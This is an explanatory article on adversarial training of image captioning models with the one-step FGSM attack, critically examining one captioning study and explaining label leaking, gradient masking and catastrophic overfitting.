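# Do gains against one-step adversarial attacks carry over to noisy photographs and crowd-sourced captions?

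## The question, the attack and the two kinds of noise

Image captioning models write a sentence that describes a photograph. They support image search and describe web pictures to people who cannot see them. Like other neural networks that take images as input, they are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the model's output goes wrong. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the model trains on altered images, alone or mixed with ordinary ones. The version that needs the least computation makes the altered images with a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

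A model often scores much better against FGSM after this training. Rashid and Rivas (2024), in *AI Safety in Practice*, reported such a gain for a captioning model on two standard photograph collections, and hoped that such work would build trust in AI for healthcare and driving. Would the same model also be better at describing a photograph that is blurred and grainy only because someone took it with a phone in a dim kitchen?

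People read at least three claims into a gain against FGSM:

- The model resists FGSM at the strength used in the test.
- The model resists every alteration up to that strength, whatever method finds it.
- The model resists image noise, meaning the grain, blur, poor light and compression that arise when someone takes, stores or sends a photograph.

The only safe inference among these claims is that a model resistant to every alteration up to a given strength also resists FGSM at that strength, because FGSM produces one of those alterations.

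### How a captioner learns

Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014), in *Show and Tell*, built a captioner from two networks. A vision encoder turns the image into features (a list of numbers), and a text decoder turns the features into words, one after another. Later systems use different networks in much the same arrangement. Rashid and Rivas used a Vision Transformer as encoder and the language model GPT-2 as decoder, while Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, worked with LLaVA, which joins an image encoder to a 7-billion-parameter language model.

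Training needs photographs with reference captions, sentences that people wrote about them. At each position the decoder receives the image features and the reference words so far, and it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The loss adds up how surprised the model was by each correct word:

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here x is the image, y the reference caption and θ the model's weights. Say the reference is "a dog runs" and the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The loss is 0.69 + 0.92 + 1.61 = 3.22. If the model had given "runs" a probability of 0.8, the loss would have been 1.83. Training adjusts the weights to lower this sum across the whole collection. When the trained model is used, there is no reference caption, so the decoder continues from its own earlier words.

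### One gradient, one step

FGSM turns the same machinery around. It leaves the weights alone and changes the image so that the loss rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it for image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The gradient ∇ₓL holds one number per pixel value, the rate at which the loss would change if that value went up. FGSM throws away the size of each number and keeps only its sign. Every value then moves by the same amount ε, up where the sign is positive and down where it is negative. Three invented pixels show the arithmetic, with ε = 8/255:

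| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value (0 to 255) | 120 | 64 | 200 |
| Gradient (pixel values rescaled to 0–1) | +0.90 | −0.02 | +0.30 |
| Sign | + | − | + |
| Value after FGSM | 128 | 56 | 208 |

Pixel B moves the full eight levels even though it hardly affects the loss. If the loss were linear near this image, it would rise by 8/255 × (0.90 + 0.02 + 0.30), or about 0.038.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Malik and colleagues attacked captioners at 4/255 and 8/255. Those are small changes, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and FGSM can push all of them in the harmful direction at once. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this effect. In a linear model, the damage grows with the number of inputs even when the change to each input stays tiny, and they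 argued that neural networks are linear enough for the same thing to happen.

FGSM became popular because it takes little computation. Earlier researchers had found adversarial examples with L-BFGS, an iterative optimiser that needs too much computation to run inside a training loop. FGSM needs only one gradient, which the backpropagation already used to train the network can supply. Goodfellow and colleagues could therefore generate new attacks against the current weights throughout training. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) reports that this takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. By contrast, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used a much slower attack in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, by their own account the first work to craft adversarial examples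 for neural captioners. They made the model output a sentence of their choosing 95.8% of the time, but they set their optimiser to 1,000 iterations and also searched over another setting, which is fine for a demonstration but impractical as a routine training step.

### Training as a minimum over a maximum

Goodfellow and colleagues trained with a loss that weighted clean images and FGSM images equally. In classifying handwritten digits, the error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Error on unaltered digits also fell slightly in their first network, from 0.94% to 0.84%, which gave an early reason to hope that attack training might help even where there is no attacker. The 17.9% was measured on the same kind of attack used in training, so on its own it supports only the claim about FGSM.

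Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down what the wider claim would require:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

For each image, the inner part of the expression is the highest loss that any perturbation δ within the budget can cause. The outer part is the choice of weights that minimizes the average of these losses over the data. Malik and colleagues use the same expression for models that write text, with the word-by-word caption loss as L.

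If the worst loss on an image is low enough, no perturbation within the budget can fool the model on that image. Nobody can compute this worst loss, the inner maximum, exactly for a large network, so every attack approximates it, and FGSM does so in a single step. Suppose the worst loss on a photograph is 5, but FGSM finds a perturbation where the loss is 2. Training then lowers the loss at that perturbation without ever measuring the worst loss.

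A model can therefore have a low loss under FGSM for two reasons, and the FGSM score alone doesn't show which one applies. Training may have lowered the loss everywhere within the budget, which is the intended result. Or it may have bent the loss surface so that one step along the gradient lands on a harmless image even though a damaging one is close by. Catastrophic overfitting is an example of the second case, in which the model suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD) but remains resistant to FGSM.

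### Worst case and average case

Everything so far concerns the worst case. Noise from a camera sensor is not chosen to be the worst case, and the difference is larger than one might expect.

Moving each of the three pixels up or down by eight levels gives eight possible patterns. On the straight-line estimate, FGSM's pattern raises the loss by 0.038, the opposite pattern lowers it by 0.038, and the average over all eight is zero. Random changes mostly cancel, so with 150,528 values and gradients of equal size, FGSM's pattern would raise the loss about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) as much as a typical random pattern moves it. Real loss surfaces curve, so the ratio is only a guide. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) analysed curved decision boundaries mathematically and confirmed what others had observed, that classifiers whose boundaries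 do not curve too sharply can withstand random noise and still fail against a chosen perturbation.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark for image classifiers, measure the average case as a probability:

$$PR(x) = \Pr_{\delta}\left[ f(x+\delta) = y \right]$$

Here f(x+δ) is the classifier's label for the perturbed image, and δ is a random draw from a stated distribution within the budget. If one perturbation in ten thousand fools the classifier, this probability is 0.9999, but the classifier still fails on that image by the worst-case standard. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argue that the worst-case standard is often too conservative, and propose training for robustness to most perturbations instead of all.

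A model with a low worst-case loss within the budget also has a low average loss there, because a maximum is never smaller than an average over the same set. Among the 229 classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained, adversarial training usually improved both kinds of robustness, though it somewhat reduced accuracy on clean images. Training on random noise helps much less against attacks. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random changes of +ε or −ε to each pixel, it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images.

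The argument covers only random changes within the budget, so it does not show that adversarial training helps with a blurred photograph. Suppose three neighbouring pixels at the edge of a dark object have values 20, 20 and 230. A simple blur replaces the middle value with the average of the three, which is 90. That is a change of 70 levels against a budget of 8. Halving the brightness of the picture would reduce the 230 to 115. Kireev and colleagues note that commonly corrupted images in general lie very far from the clean image by the distances that adversarial training uses. Any benefit for real photographs has to come from something the model learned beyond its training budget, and no inequality guarantees that, so it has to be measured.

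### Scoring a sentence

A classifier's label can be marked right or wrong, but captions are harder to score because a photograph has many good ones. As Chen and colleagues observe, treating each possible sentence as its own class would create an enormous number of classes and count paraphrases as errors. Researchers instead score the model's caption by its overlap with the reference captions. The clean score is measured on unaltered test images, and the robust score on the same images under a named attack.

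BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, devised for machine translation, counts shared word sequences. Suppose a photograph has two references:

- "a brown dog runs on the grass"
- "a dog is crossing a field"

The model outputs "a dog sits on the grass". Five of its six words appear in a reference, and so do three of its five word pairs ("a dog", "on the", "the grass"). BLEU-2 is the geometric mean of those fractions, √(5/6 × 3/5), or 0.71. The penalty for short captions does not apply because one reference also has six words. BLEU-4 also includes the fractions for three-word and four-word sequences. None of the four-word sequences matches, so the product is zero and so is the score, which is one reason researchers pool the counts over a whole test set.

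However, the dog is not sitting. A correct caption such as "the puppy races through a meadow" gets a BLEU-2 of zero because it shares no word pair with either reference.

CIDEr (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) gives more weight to informative words. Each word or sequence receives a weight of log(N/n), where N is the number of images in the collection and n is the number whose references contain it. Suppose that, in a collection of 1,000 images, "a", "on", "the" and "is" occur in the references for every image, and each other word in our example occurs for 100. The common words get log 1 = 0 and drop out, while the others all get the same weight. This reduces the model's caption to "dog, sits, grass", and CIDEr takes its cosine similarity (1 for the same mix of weighted words, 0 for no overlap) with each reference. The result is 2/√12 = 0.58 for the first and 1/√9 = 0.33 for the second,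 an average of 0.46. The full score repeats this for sequences of two, three and four words and averages the four results. CIDEr-D, a common variant, adds safeguards against gaming the formula and multiplies the score by ten. CIDEr no longer rewards the model for writing "on the", but it still gives no credit for the similarity in meaning between "dog" and "puppy" or "grass" and "meadow".

### Noise in the picture and noise in the words

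Image noise changes the input, x. Caption noise changes the reference caption, y, through the errors, omissions, mismatches and disagreement found in captions from crowd workers or the web. These experiments use y both as the training target and to score the model's output, so caption noise can harm both training and evaluation. If the reference for a photograph of a dog reads "a cat runs", training raises the probability of "cat". If the same mistake is in the test set, a model that correctly writes "dog" loses points.

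Besides making mistakes, caption writers naturally disagree about what is important in a scene. In *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) asked crowd workers to describe all the important parts of a scene in at least eight words and to leave out unimportant details. To measure how much people's captions differed, they collected one extra human caption per test image and scored it as if a model had written it. Against five references, the human captions got a BLEU-4 of 0.217 and a CIDEr-D of 0.854. Against forty references, on a subset of the images, BLEU-4 rose to 0.471 because each caption had more chances to match. Vinyals and colleagues had already reported a BLEU-4 of 0.277 (written as 27.7, since papers often multiply these scores by 100) for their 2014 network on other COCO photographs. That the network scored higher than people did against five references is better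 evidence about BLEU than about the network.

Adversarial training with FGSM changes x but not y, so it cannot directly correct a wrong caption. It also depends on the caption, because the gradient comes from the loss on y. When the reference caption for a dog is "cat", FGSM changes the pixels to make "cat" less likely, and some of those changes may make "dog" more likely. The model then trains on the altered image with "cat" still as the target.

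## What one captioning experiment with a one-step attack shows

Rashid and Rivas tested whether a captioner needs adversarial training in all its parts or only in one. Their vision encoder splits a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into 16 by 16 pixel patches and condenses them into one vector, from which GPT-2 writes the caption. They used Flickr8k (8,000 photographs from Flickr) and COCO (123,287 photographs from various online sources), both with five human captions per photograph. They always used FGSM with ε = 0.1 as the attack.

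They went through five phases on each collection:

1. Train the captioner on unaltered photographs, as a clean baseline.
2. Make FGSM versions of the training and test photographs, train on these and evaluate.
3. Train on unaltered photographs and FGSM versions together.
4. Do the same with the vision encoder frozen, so that only the text decoder learns.
5. Do the same with the text decoder frozen, so that only the vision encoder learns.

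These are the BLEU scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Flickr8k, training set | Flickr8k, test set | COCO, training set | COCO, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean baseline | 0.285 | 0.232 | 0.3000 | 0.2812 |
| Adversarial examples | 0.164 | 0.143 | 0.1464 | 0.1430 |
| Adversarial training | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.2910 | 0.2890 |
| Adversarial training, encoder frozen | 0.200 | 0.181 | 0.2601 | 0.2500 |
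| Adversarial training, decoder frozen | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.0900 | 0.0920 |

Rashid and Rivas don't specify which version of BLEU they used, but it was probably BLEU-4. Vinyals and colleagues' 2014 network had a BLEU-4 of 0.277 on COCO, while their BLEU-1 scores, which count only single words, were above 0.6 on Flickr photographs. In their COCO tests, random captions got a BLEU-4 of 0.046, and a nearest-neighbour method, which reuses the caption of a similar image, got 0.099. If Rashid and Rivas did use BLEU-4, the COCO captioner with the frozen decoder (0.0920) was no better than the nearest-neighbour method.

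### How much of the loss came back

The obvious way to summarise the table is to ask what share of the damage adversarial training repaired:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{adversarial training} - \text{adversarial examples}}{\text{clean baseline} - \text{adversarial examples}}$$

On Flickr8k, full adversarial training recovered 0.072 of the 0.089 lost to the attack, or about 81%. On COCO it recovered 0.1460 after a loss of 0.1382, or about 106%, slightly more than the model had lost. With the encoder frozen, the shares are 43% on Flickr8k and 77% on COCO. Rashid and Rivas call this decoder-only training comparable to full adversarial training, which is fair for COCO but generous for Flickr8k, where it recovered about half as much.

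All these percentages assume that the baseline row is the ordinary captioner on clean photographs, the "adversarial examples" row is that same captioner on attacked photographs, and the "adversarial training" row is the retrained captioner on attacked photographs. Rashid and Rivas don't state this explicitly, and some of their wording suggests otherwise.

### Which model, on which images?

For the "adversarial examples" row, Rashid and Rivas write that they used the FGSM samples to train the model, and that for COCO they trained it solely on adversarial examples. Yet they conclude from the low score that one altered version of each image was enough to degrade their captioner. That conclusion would follow if they had attacked the baseline model, but if they trained a new model on attacked images, the low score could just mean that such images make poor training material.

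If the row reports an attack on the baseline, FGSM removed 38% of the BLEU score on Flickr8k and 49% on COCO. If it describes a newly trained model, the experiment didn't measure the undefended captioner under attack, so the loss to be recovered is unknown and the 81% and 106% only compare training methods.

The "adversarial training" row is unclear in another way. In their conclusion, Rashid and Rivas write that adversarially trained models perform slightly worse than models trained on clean data, and that safety therefore improves without much loss of accuracy. That is how one would describe a clean score. But they also take the same numbers as evidence that the training mitigates attacks, which only a robust score can support. The 0.215 on Flickr8k could mean any of the following:

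- On attacked test images, it is a robust score, and the 81% stands if the row above it was an attack on the baseline.
- On clean test images, it is the price of adversarial training (0.017 BLEU), and nobody measured the robustness.
- On an even mixture, it hides two different scores. If the clean half stayed at 0.232, the attacked half would have scored roughly 0.198, and the share recovered would be about 62%.

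Even if the test images were attacked, it is still unclear whether Rashid and Rivas computed new perturbations against each retrained model or reused the ones from phase 2. Goodfellow and colleagues' results on handwritten digits suggest that this can matter a lot. Their ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images made against itself but only 40.9% of those made against an adversarially trained network. The source hardly mattered for the adversarially trained network, which misclassified 17.9% of FGSM images made against itself and 19.6% of those made against the ordinary network. So reused images can make a model look much more robust than it is, but they don't always do so.

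### A score above the clean baseline

Rashid and Rivas write in their discussion that adversarial training does not fully restore the baseline level. This is true of Flickr8k and the COCO training set, but on the COCO test set the adversarially trained model scored 0.2890 against a baseline of 0.2812. If the higher score comes from attacked images, the retrained captioner described them better than the ordinary captioner described intact ones. That would be surprising for a defence, and at least four other explanations are more mundane.

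The COCO difference of 0.0078 in BLEU may be chance. Rashid and Rivas averaged three runs for the two frozen versions, but they mention no repeats for the baseline or for full adversarial training, and they give no spread for any row. These omissions matter because results vary between training runs. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained one digit network five times, changing only the random seeds, four runs had an error of 0.77% and the fifth had 0.83%. BLEU is also sensitive to details that have nothing to do with robustness. Vinyals and colleagues lost about 0.02, more than twice the COCO difference, when their decoder kept one candidate sentence at a time instead of twenty.

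The extra training data may have helped. Adding an FGSM version of every photograph doubles the number of examples, and unless Rashid and Rivas shortened the training, it also doubles the number of weight updates per pass through the data. They did not train a control model on the same number of extra images with, say, random noise. However, the score fell on Flickr8k, which counts against this explanation, because Flickr8k has about a fifteenth as many photographs as COCO and one would expect it to benefit more from additional examples.

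Label leaking may also occur. The perturbation depends on the reference caption, so the model may learn to infer parts of the caption from the perturbation. This can raise a test score only if the test images were attacked.

Finally, the test images may have been clean, in which case 0.2890 is an ordinary clean score and does not measure resistance to attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed their lower error on unaltered digits to regularisation, in which adversarial training kept the network from fitting the peculiarities of its training examples. The BLEU scores fit that explanation. The baseline scored higher on training photographs than on test photographs by 0.053 on Flickr8k and 0.019 on COCO, but after adversarial training both gaps shrank to 0.002.

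A reader can't rule out any of these, though the published scores are evidence against memorisation, since the adversarially trained model did worse than the baseline on the COCO training set but better on the test set. Testing the others would require a clean score and a robust score for each model, from several training runs.

### How strong was the attack?

Rashid and Rivas don't say which pixel scale their budget of 0.1 applies to. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it is a tenth of the range, or 25.5/255. But many Vision Transformers use another scale. Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine learning models, distributes one widely used version with a configuration file that rescales pixels to run from −1 to 1. If Rashid and Rivas added the perturbation after that step, 0.1 is only a twentieth of the range, or 12.75/255.

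Both figures are well above the 4/255 and 8/255 that Malik and colleagues used to attack their captioners. A shift of 25 levels in every pixel is usually visible as texture in smooth areas such as sky, although Rashid and Rivas describe the changes as imperceptible.

A larger budget doesn't automatically make a result stronger. FGSM always uses the full ε, so a captioner trained and tested this way is given only unperturbed photographs and photographs with a large perturbation. Its scores therefore don't show how well it would perform under an FGSM attack at 8/255. Rashid and Rivas ran no multi-step attack at any budget.

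### Does the decoder provide the robustness?

Rashid and Rivas recommend training only the text decoder, which they present as the key to robustness. In their explanation, the frozen encoder keeps supplying reliable features, and the decoder learns to write captions from them. A frozen decoder cannot adjust when the encoder's features change.

That may be right, but the same pattern could appear without an attack. Vinyals and colleagues, whose model was not under attack, also left their vision encoder's weights unchanged because changing them made the captions worse. A decoder that has never learned to caption, however, will do badly whatever the encoder learns. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, when a user joins a pretrained encoder to a pretrained decoder, the cross-attention layers, through which the decoder receives image information, might start from random values.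 Freezing the decoder would then freeze those random layers too. Rashid and Rivas don't give enough detail about their starting weights to tell whether this happened, but it would explain why the Flickr8k model with the frozen decoder scored only 0.060 even on its own training photographs.

The experiment lacks a simple control that freezes each part in turn and trains only on clean photographs. If the model with the frozen decoder also scores about 0.05 in that control, the collapse comes from how the model learns to caption and is unrelated to robustness.

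The saving in computation is also uncertain because Rashid and Rivas report no training times. Freezing the encoder avoids updating its weights, but FGSM needs the gradient at the pixels, which requires backpropagating through the whole encoder unless the attacked images are made once and reused.

### What holds on any reading

Some of the findings don't depend on how these ambiguities are resolved. On both collections, the captioner trained on clean and attacked photographs together scored far above the "adversarial examples" row and came within 0.017 of the clean baseline or passed it. The other three rows came in the same order on both collections, which differ greatly in size, so the large differences are unlikely to be accidents. Training the decoder alone gave a score more than two and a half times as high as training the encoder alone. If the "adversarial examples" row is an attack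 on the baseline, a single gradient step removed between a third and a half of this captioner's BLEU score.

However, the success of the mixed training does not necessarily extend to other captioners. When Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to LLaVA with an ordinary, non-robust encoder, its average clean CIDEr fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and its score under their strongest attack was zero.

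### Real photographs are not yet a real-world test

One could argue that the third claim, about image noise, needs no separate test, because Flickr8k and COCO already consist of real photographs, some presumably dark or blurred, with captions written by people. On this view, a captioner that improves on these datasets has already improved on real-world noise.

The baseline and the adversarially trained model learned from the same grainy photographs and careless captions, and their test photographs came from the same collection. The experiment varied the FGSM perturbation and which parts of the model were trained, but not the image noise or caption noise, so a difference between two rows cannot show how either model responds to more noise or a different kind of noise.

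Bad photographs may also be too rare to affect the average much. Suppose 2% of the COCO test photographs are so blurred that the baseline gets nothing right on them. If BLEU were a simple average over photographs, a model that handled these as well as all the others would gain less than 0.006, which is smaller than the unexplained 0.0078. Worse performance on blurred photographs could be just as hard to detect.

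For captioners without adversarial training, a score on one real collection guarantees little about the score on another. The COCO-trained network of Vinyals and colleagues lost about 10 BLEU points when they tested it on the Flickr collections. On SBU, a set of photographs captioned by the owners who uploaded them, a model trained on SBU had a BLEU-1 of 28, and the COCO-trained one had 16. In *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (2020), three captioners trained on COCO had CIDEr scores of 19 to 20 on photographs by blind photographers, while the same designs reached 50 to 61 when they trained from scratch or continued training on such photographs.

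Image quality is only part of the cause of these drops. Blind photographers also photograph different things, and only 54.4% of the 3,000 most common words in their captions are among the 3,000 most common in COCO's. Even so, good results on COCO did not carry over to the blind photographers' collection, although both consist of real photographs with human captions.

FGSM perturbations don't look much like camera noise, either. When Rashid and Rivas subtracted the original photographs from the attacked ones, they saw square patterns, which they attribute to the Vision Transformer dividing an image into patches. A captioner could learn to ignore this grid without getting any better at captioning grainy or blurry photographs, which have no such grid.

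### The 2025 follow-up

A year later, the same researchers did test noise, in *A Framework for Evaluating Vision-Language Model Safety* (Rashid and Rivas, 2025). They had CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classify 300 images from the Caltech-256 collection. For each image they raised the noise in steps of 0.01 until CLIP got the label wrong, then averaged the results into one pattern for each of three noise types. CLIP's accuracy was 95% on clean images, between 66% and 68% with the three noise patterns, and 9.35% under FGSM. One would expect a worst-case change to lower accuracy more than an average one, as happened here, but the size of the gap means little because the researchers don't report how much FGSM was allowed to change each image.

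The experiment's "Vulnerability Score" is a weighted average of the percentage of accuracy lost to noise and the percentage lost to FGSM. With Gaussian noise and equal weights, CLIP's losses of 28.9% and 90.2% give a score of about 59.5. A model that lost 70% to noise and 49% to FGSM would get about the same score. If adversarial training made a model better against FGSM but worse against noise, the score could stay the same, so it is more informative to read the two losses separately.

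The follow-up tests a classifier with added noise, and it includes no captioner or adversarially trained model. Rashid and Rivas reported a gain against FGSM for their adversarially trained captioner, but they have not yet tested that captioner on noisy photographs.

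## How a model can resist a one-step attack without being robust

Even if Rashid and Rivas's captioner withstands FGSM, it may still have errors that FGSM no longer finds. Researchers have often seen this in image classifiers and describe three overlapping forms of it: label leaking, gradient masking (in which the model's gradients no longer point to its errors) and catastrophic overfitting. One model can have several of them.

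### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained the Inception v3 classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Half of the images in each training batch had been altered by FGSM. The trained network correctly classified 76.6% of clean photographs and 88.7% of photographs that FGSM had altered by eight levels out of 255. FGSM raised accuracy by about twelve points, so it was not an effective attack on this network.

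One proposed explanation is that FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so a photograph labelled "dog" is changed differently than it would be if it were labelled "cat". A single step also changes the image in a simple, predictable way. During training, the network is given many images of dogs that contain a dog-specific pattern, and it can learn to recognise the pattern as well as the dog. At test time, FGSM uses the correct label again, so it adds a pattern that indicates the answer.

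Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked when the network correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label but misclassifies the same image when the attack doesn't use it. As a control, they replaced FGSM with a single step towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, which doesn't require the true label. With this attack in both training and testing, accuracy was 77.3% on clean photographs and 73.4% on those perturbed by eight levels, so it was no longer higher on attacked photographs than on clean ones. This surplus also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise.

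A robust score above the clean score is a good reason to suspect leaking, but leaking can also occur when the robust score is lower. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained two years earlier and found up to 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused many more errors than leaking corrected.

Researchers disagree somewhat about the mechanism. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones, even when the attack had no access to the true label. Such an attack cannot leak the label, so something else must have helped the network. The paper suggests that gradients at the clean and attacked images become slightly negatively correlated at small budgets, so a step meant to raise the loss lowers it.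 If that is right, some of what looks like label leaking is due to a misshapen loss surface.

### Could a reference caption leak?

Kurakin and colleagues studied labels. Extending their result to captions is a plausible inference, because a captioner's FGSM perturbation depends on every word of the reference caption.

If a photograph has the references "a brown dog runs on the grass" and "a dog is crossing a field", and FGSM uses the first, the perturbation is designed to make "brown", "runs" and "grass" less likely. It does not directly target "crossing" or "field". A captioner trained on thousands of photographs with "grass" in the reference, each with a pattern designed to make that word less likely, could learn to write "grass" when it detects the pattern.

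This could help a captioner more than a classifier. The perturbation reveals whether the annotator wrote "grass" or "field", which the photograph can't settle, and BLEU rewards the exact word. The captioner could then score higher on attacked images than on clean ones without recognizing their contents any better. However, all the words in a caption contribute to one perturbation, and few captions occur twice, whereas each ImageNet label recurs hundreds of times, so the signal may be too muddled to learn.

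Leaking of the reference caption through the perturbation is one of several possible reasons why Rashid and Rivas's adversarially trained captioner beat the clean baseline on COCO. This is easy to test because each photograph has five references. The test is to compute the perturbation from one reference, then score the model's caption against that reference and each of the other four. If the captioner uses leaked information, its caption should match the reference used for the attack better than the others, and by a wider margin than on clean photographs.

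### Gradient masking

Adversarial training can raise a network's accuracy against a one-step attack without making it robust, even when the attack doesn't use the label. Kurakin and colleagues used it to raise accuracy against such an attack from 27.2% to 74.5%, with pixel values changed by up to eight levels. But when they attacked with ten small steps of the same kind, the adversarially trained network got only 3.0% of the photographs right, compared with 1.8% for the ordinary network.

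Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, traced this apparent robustness to gradient masking. One-step adversarial training encourages low loss only at the points the attack reaches, so a model whose loss surface misdirects the attack can do as well in training as one that is robust.

A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose an attacker can change a single number by up to eight levels in either direction. These are invented losses for an ordinary model and a masked one:

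| Change in level | −8 | −4 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +4 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, ordinary model | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Loss, masked model | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

At zero, both losses rise to the right, so FGSM moves the input to +8 in both cases. The ordinary model's loss is highest there, at 3.0, so it gives the correct answer a probability of about 5%. The masked model's loss at +8 is 0.2 and its probability is 82%, slightly better than the 74% on the unaltered input. But its loss is still 3.0 at −8. FGSM misses that point because a small bump in the loss around zero makes the gradient point the other way.

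Taking two steps of four levels doesn't help, because the loss at +4 rises to the left and the second step returns the attack to 0. A random jump before computing the gradient is more useful. If the jump goes to −4, the loss rises to the left and a step of four levels reaches −8. If it goes to +4, the step leads back to 0, so in this example the random jump works half the time.

Tramèr and colleagues found the same thing in the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. It misclassified 22.0% of clean photographs and 26.6% of those altered by the label-free one-step attack at 16/256, so it looked very robust. When they used half of that 16/256 for a random jump and the other half for the gradient step, the error rate rose to 64.8%. With two gradient steps and no jump, it reached only 58.3%. For this network, the gradient at the original image was a worse guide than a random direction.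 On the ordinary Inception v3, two gradient steps did more damage than the random jump (86.3% against 80.0%), as expected when gradients are informative.

The adversarially trained network's error rate was 36.3% on perturbations computed on a different, undefended network, higher than on perturbations computed on the network itself. This is a bad sign, because an attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one who has never seen it. The reverse test also shows that adversarial training had weakened the attack itself. An undefended Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of photographs with perturbations from the ordinary Inception v3, but only 31.1% with perturbations from the adversarially trained version.

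The trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), so its loss had not simply become flat, which would have been a good thing. Instead, the gradients had changed direction. Tramèr and colleagues compared the one-step and multi-step perturbations by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. The similarity was only 0.13 for the ordinary network and fell to 0.02 for the trained one.

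The average also combines two very different groups of photographs. Tramèr and colleagues took 500 photographs that the network classified correctly and looked for harmful directions aligned with its gradient. At budgets of 10/256 and above, they found none for about 80% of the photographs and at least 90 mutually perpendicular ones for most of the rest.

This makes the source of Rashid and Rivas's test perturbations more important. If they reused the ones computed on the baseline captioner, gradient masking can't explain the gain, because the retrained captioner's gradients weren't used in the attack. The captioner might still have learned to ignore only the kind of perturbation computed on the baseline. If they computed new perturbations against the retrained captioner, masking is a serious possibility.

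### Catastrophic overfitting

Kurakin and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues examined networks at the end of training. In *Fast is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) tracked robustness during training and found that it can be present for a while and then vanish. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255, and tested them with the multi-step attack PGD, using 50 steps and ten random starting points.

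After plain FGSM training, the network classified 85.18% of clean images correctly but 0.00% of images attacked with PGD. Stopping the same training early gave 71.14% and 38.86%, so the network had been fairly robust before further training removed that robustness. Starting each training perturbation from a random point prevented this loss and gave 44.01% accuracy under PGD, but doubling the length of the gradient step reduced it to 0.00% again.

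Wong and colleagues called the failure catastrophic overfitting. The name can mislead, because PGD accuracy falls to zero even on the training images, whereas a model that overfits in the usual sense does well on those and badly on new ones. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) say in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* that the network overfits to the weaker attack.

The most detailed record of a collapse comes from Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. Pan trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches (a batch is the group of images behind one weight update). In three runs the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. These are the measurements on either side of it, where PGD-10 means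 PGD with ten steps:

| | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the one-step and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Judged by clean accuracy alone, training seemed to have just improved, and the network still withstood the FGSM attack used in training. The cosine between the one-step direction and the harmful one explains both observations. Once the two directions are unrelated, FGSM images are about as easy to classify as clean images. The network is then in effect training on clean data, so its clean accuracy improves.

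The cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy dropped, a short warning that measurements taken once per epoch miss. Of the images that were robust at first, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. These tended to be the images that the network had classified by the smallest margin. When Pan trained a second network independently, images became vulnerable in a broadly similar order (a rank correlation of 0.48).

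A multi-step test doesn't necessarily reveal the collapse. Accuracy appeared to rise to 86% under PGD with three steps of 2/255, while PGD-10 was breaking the network. Pan regards this as a textbook case of gradient masking and cites *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. Wong and colleagues had detected collapses with only five steps, so no number of steps is safe for every model.

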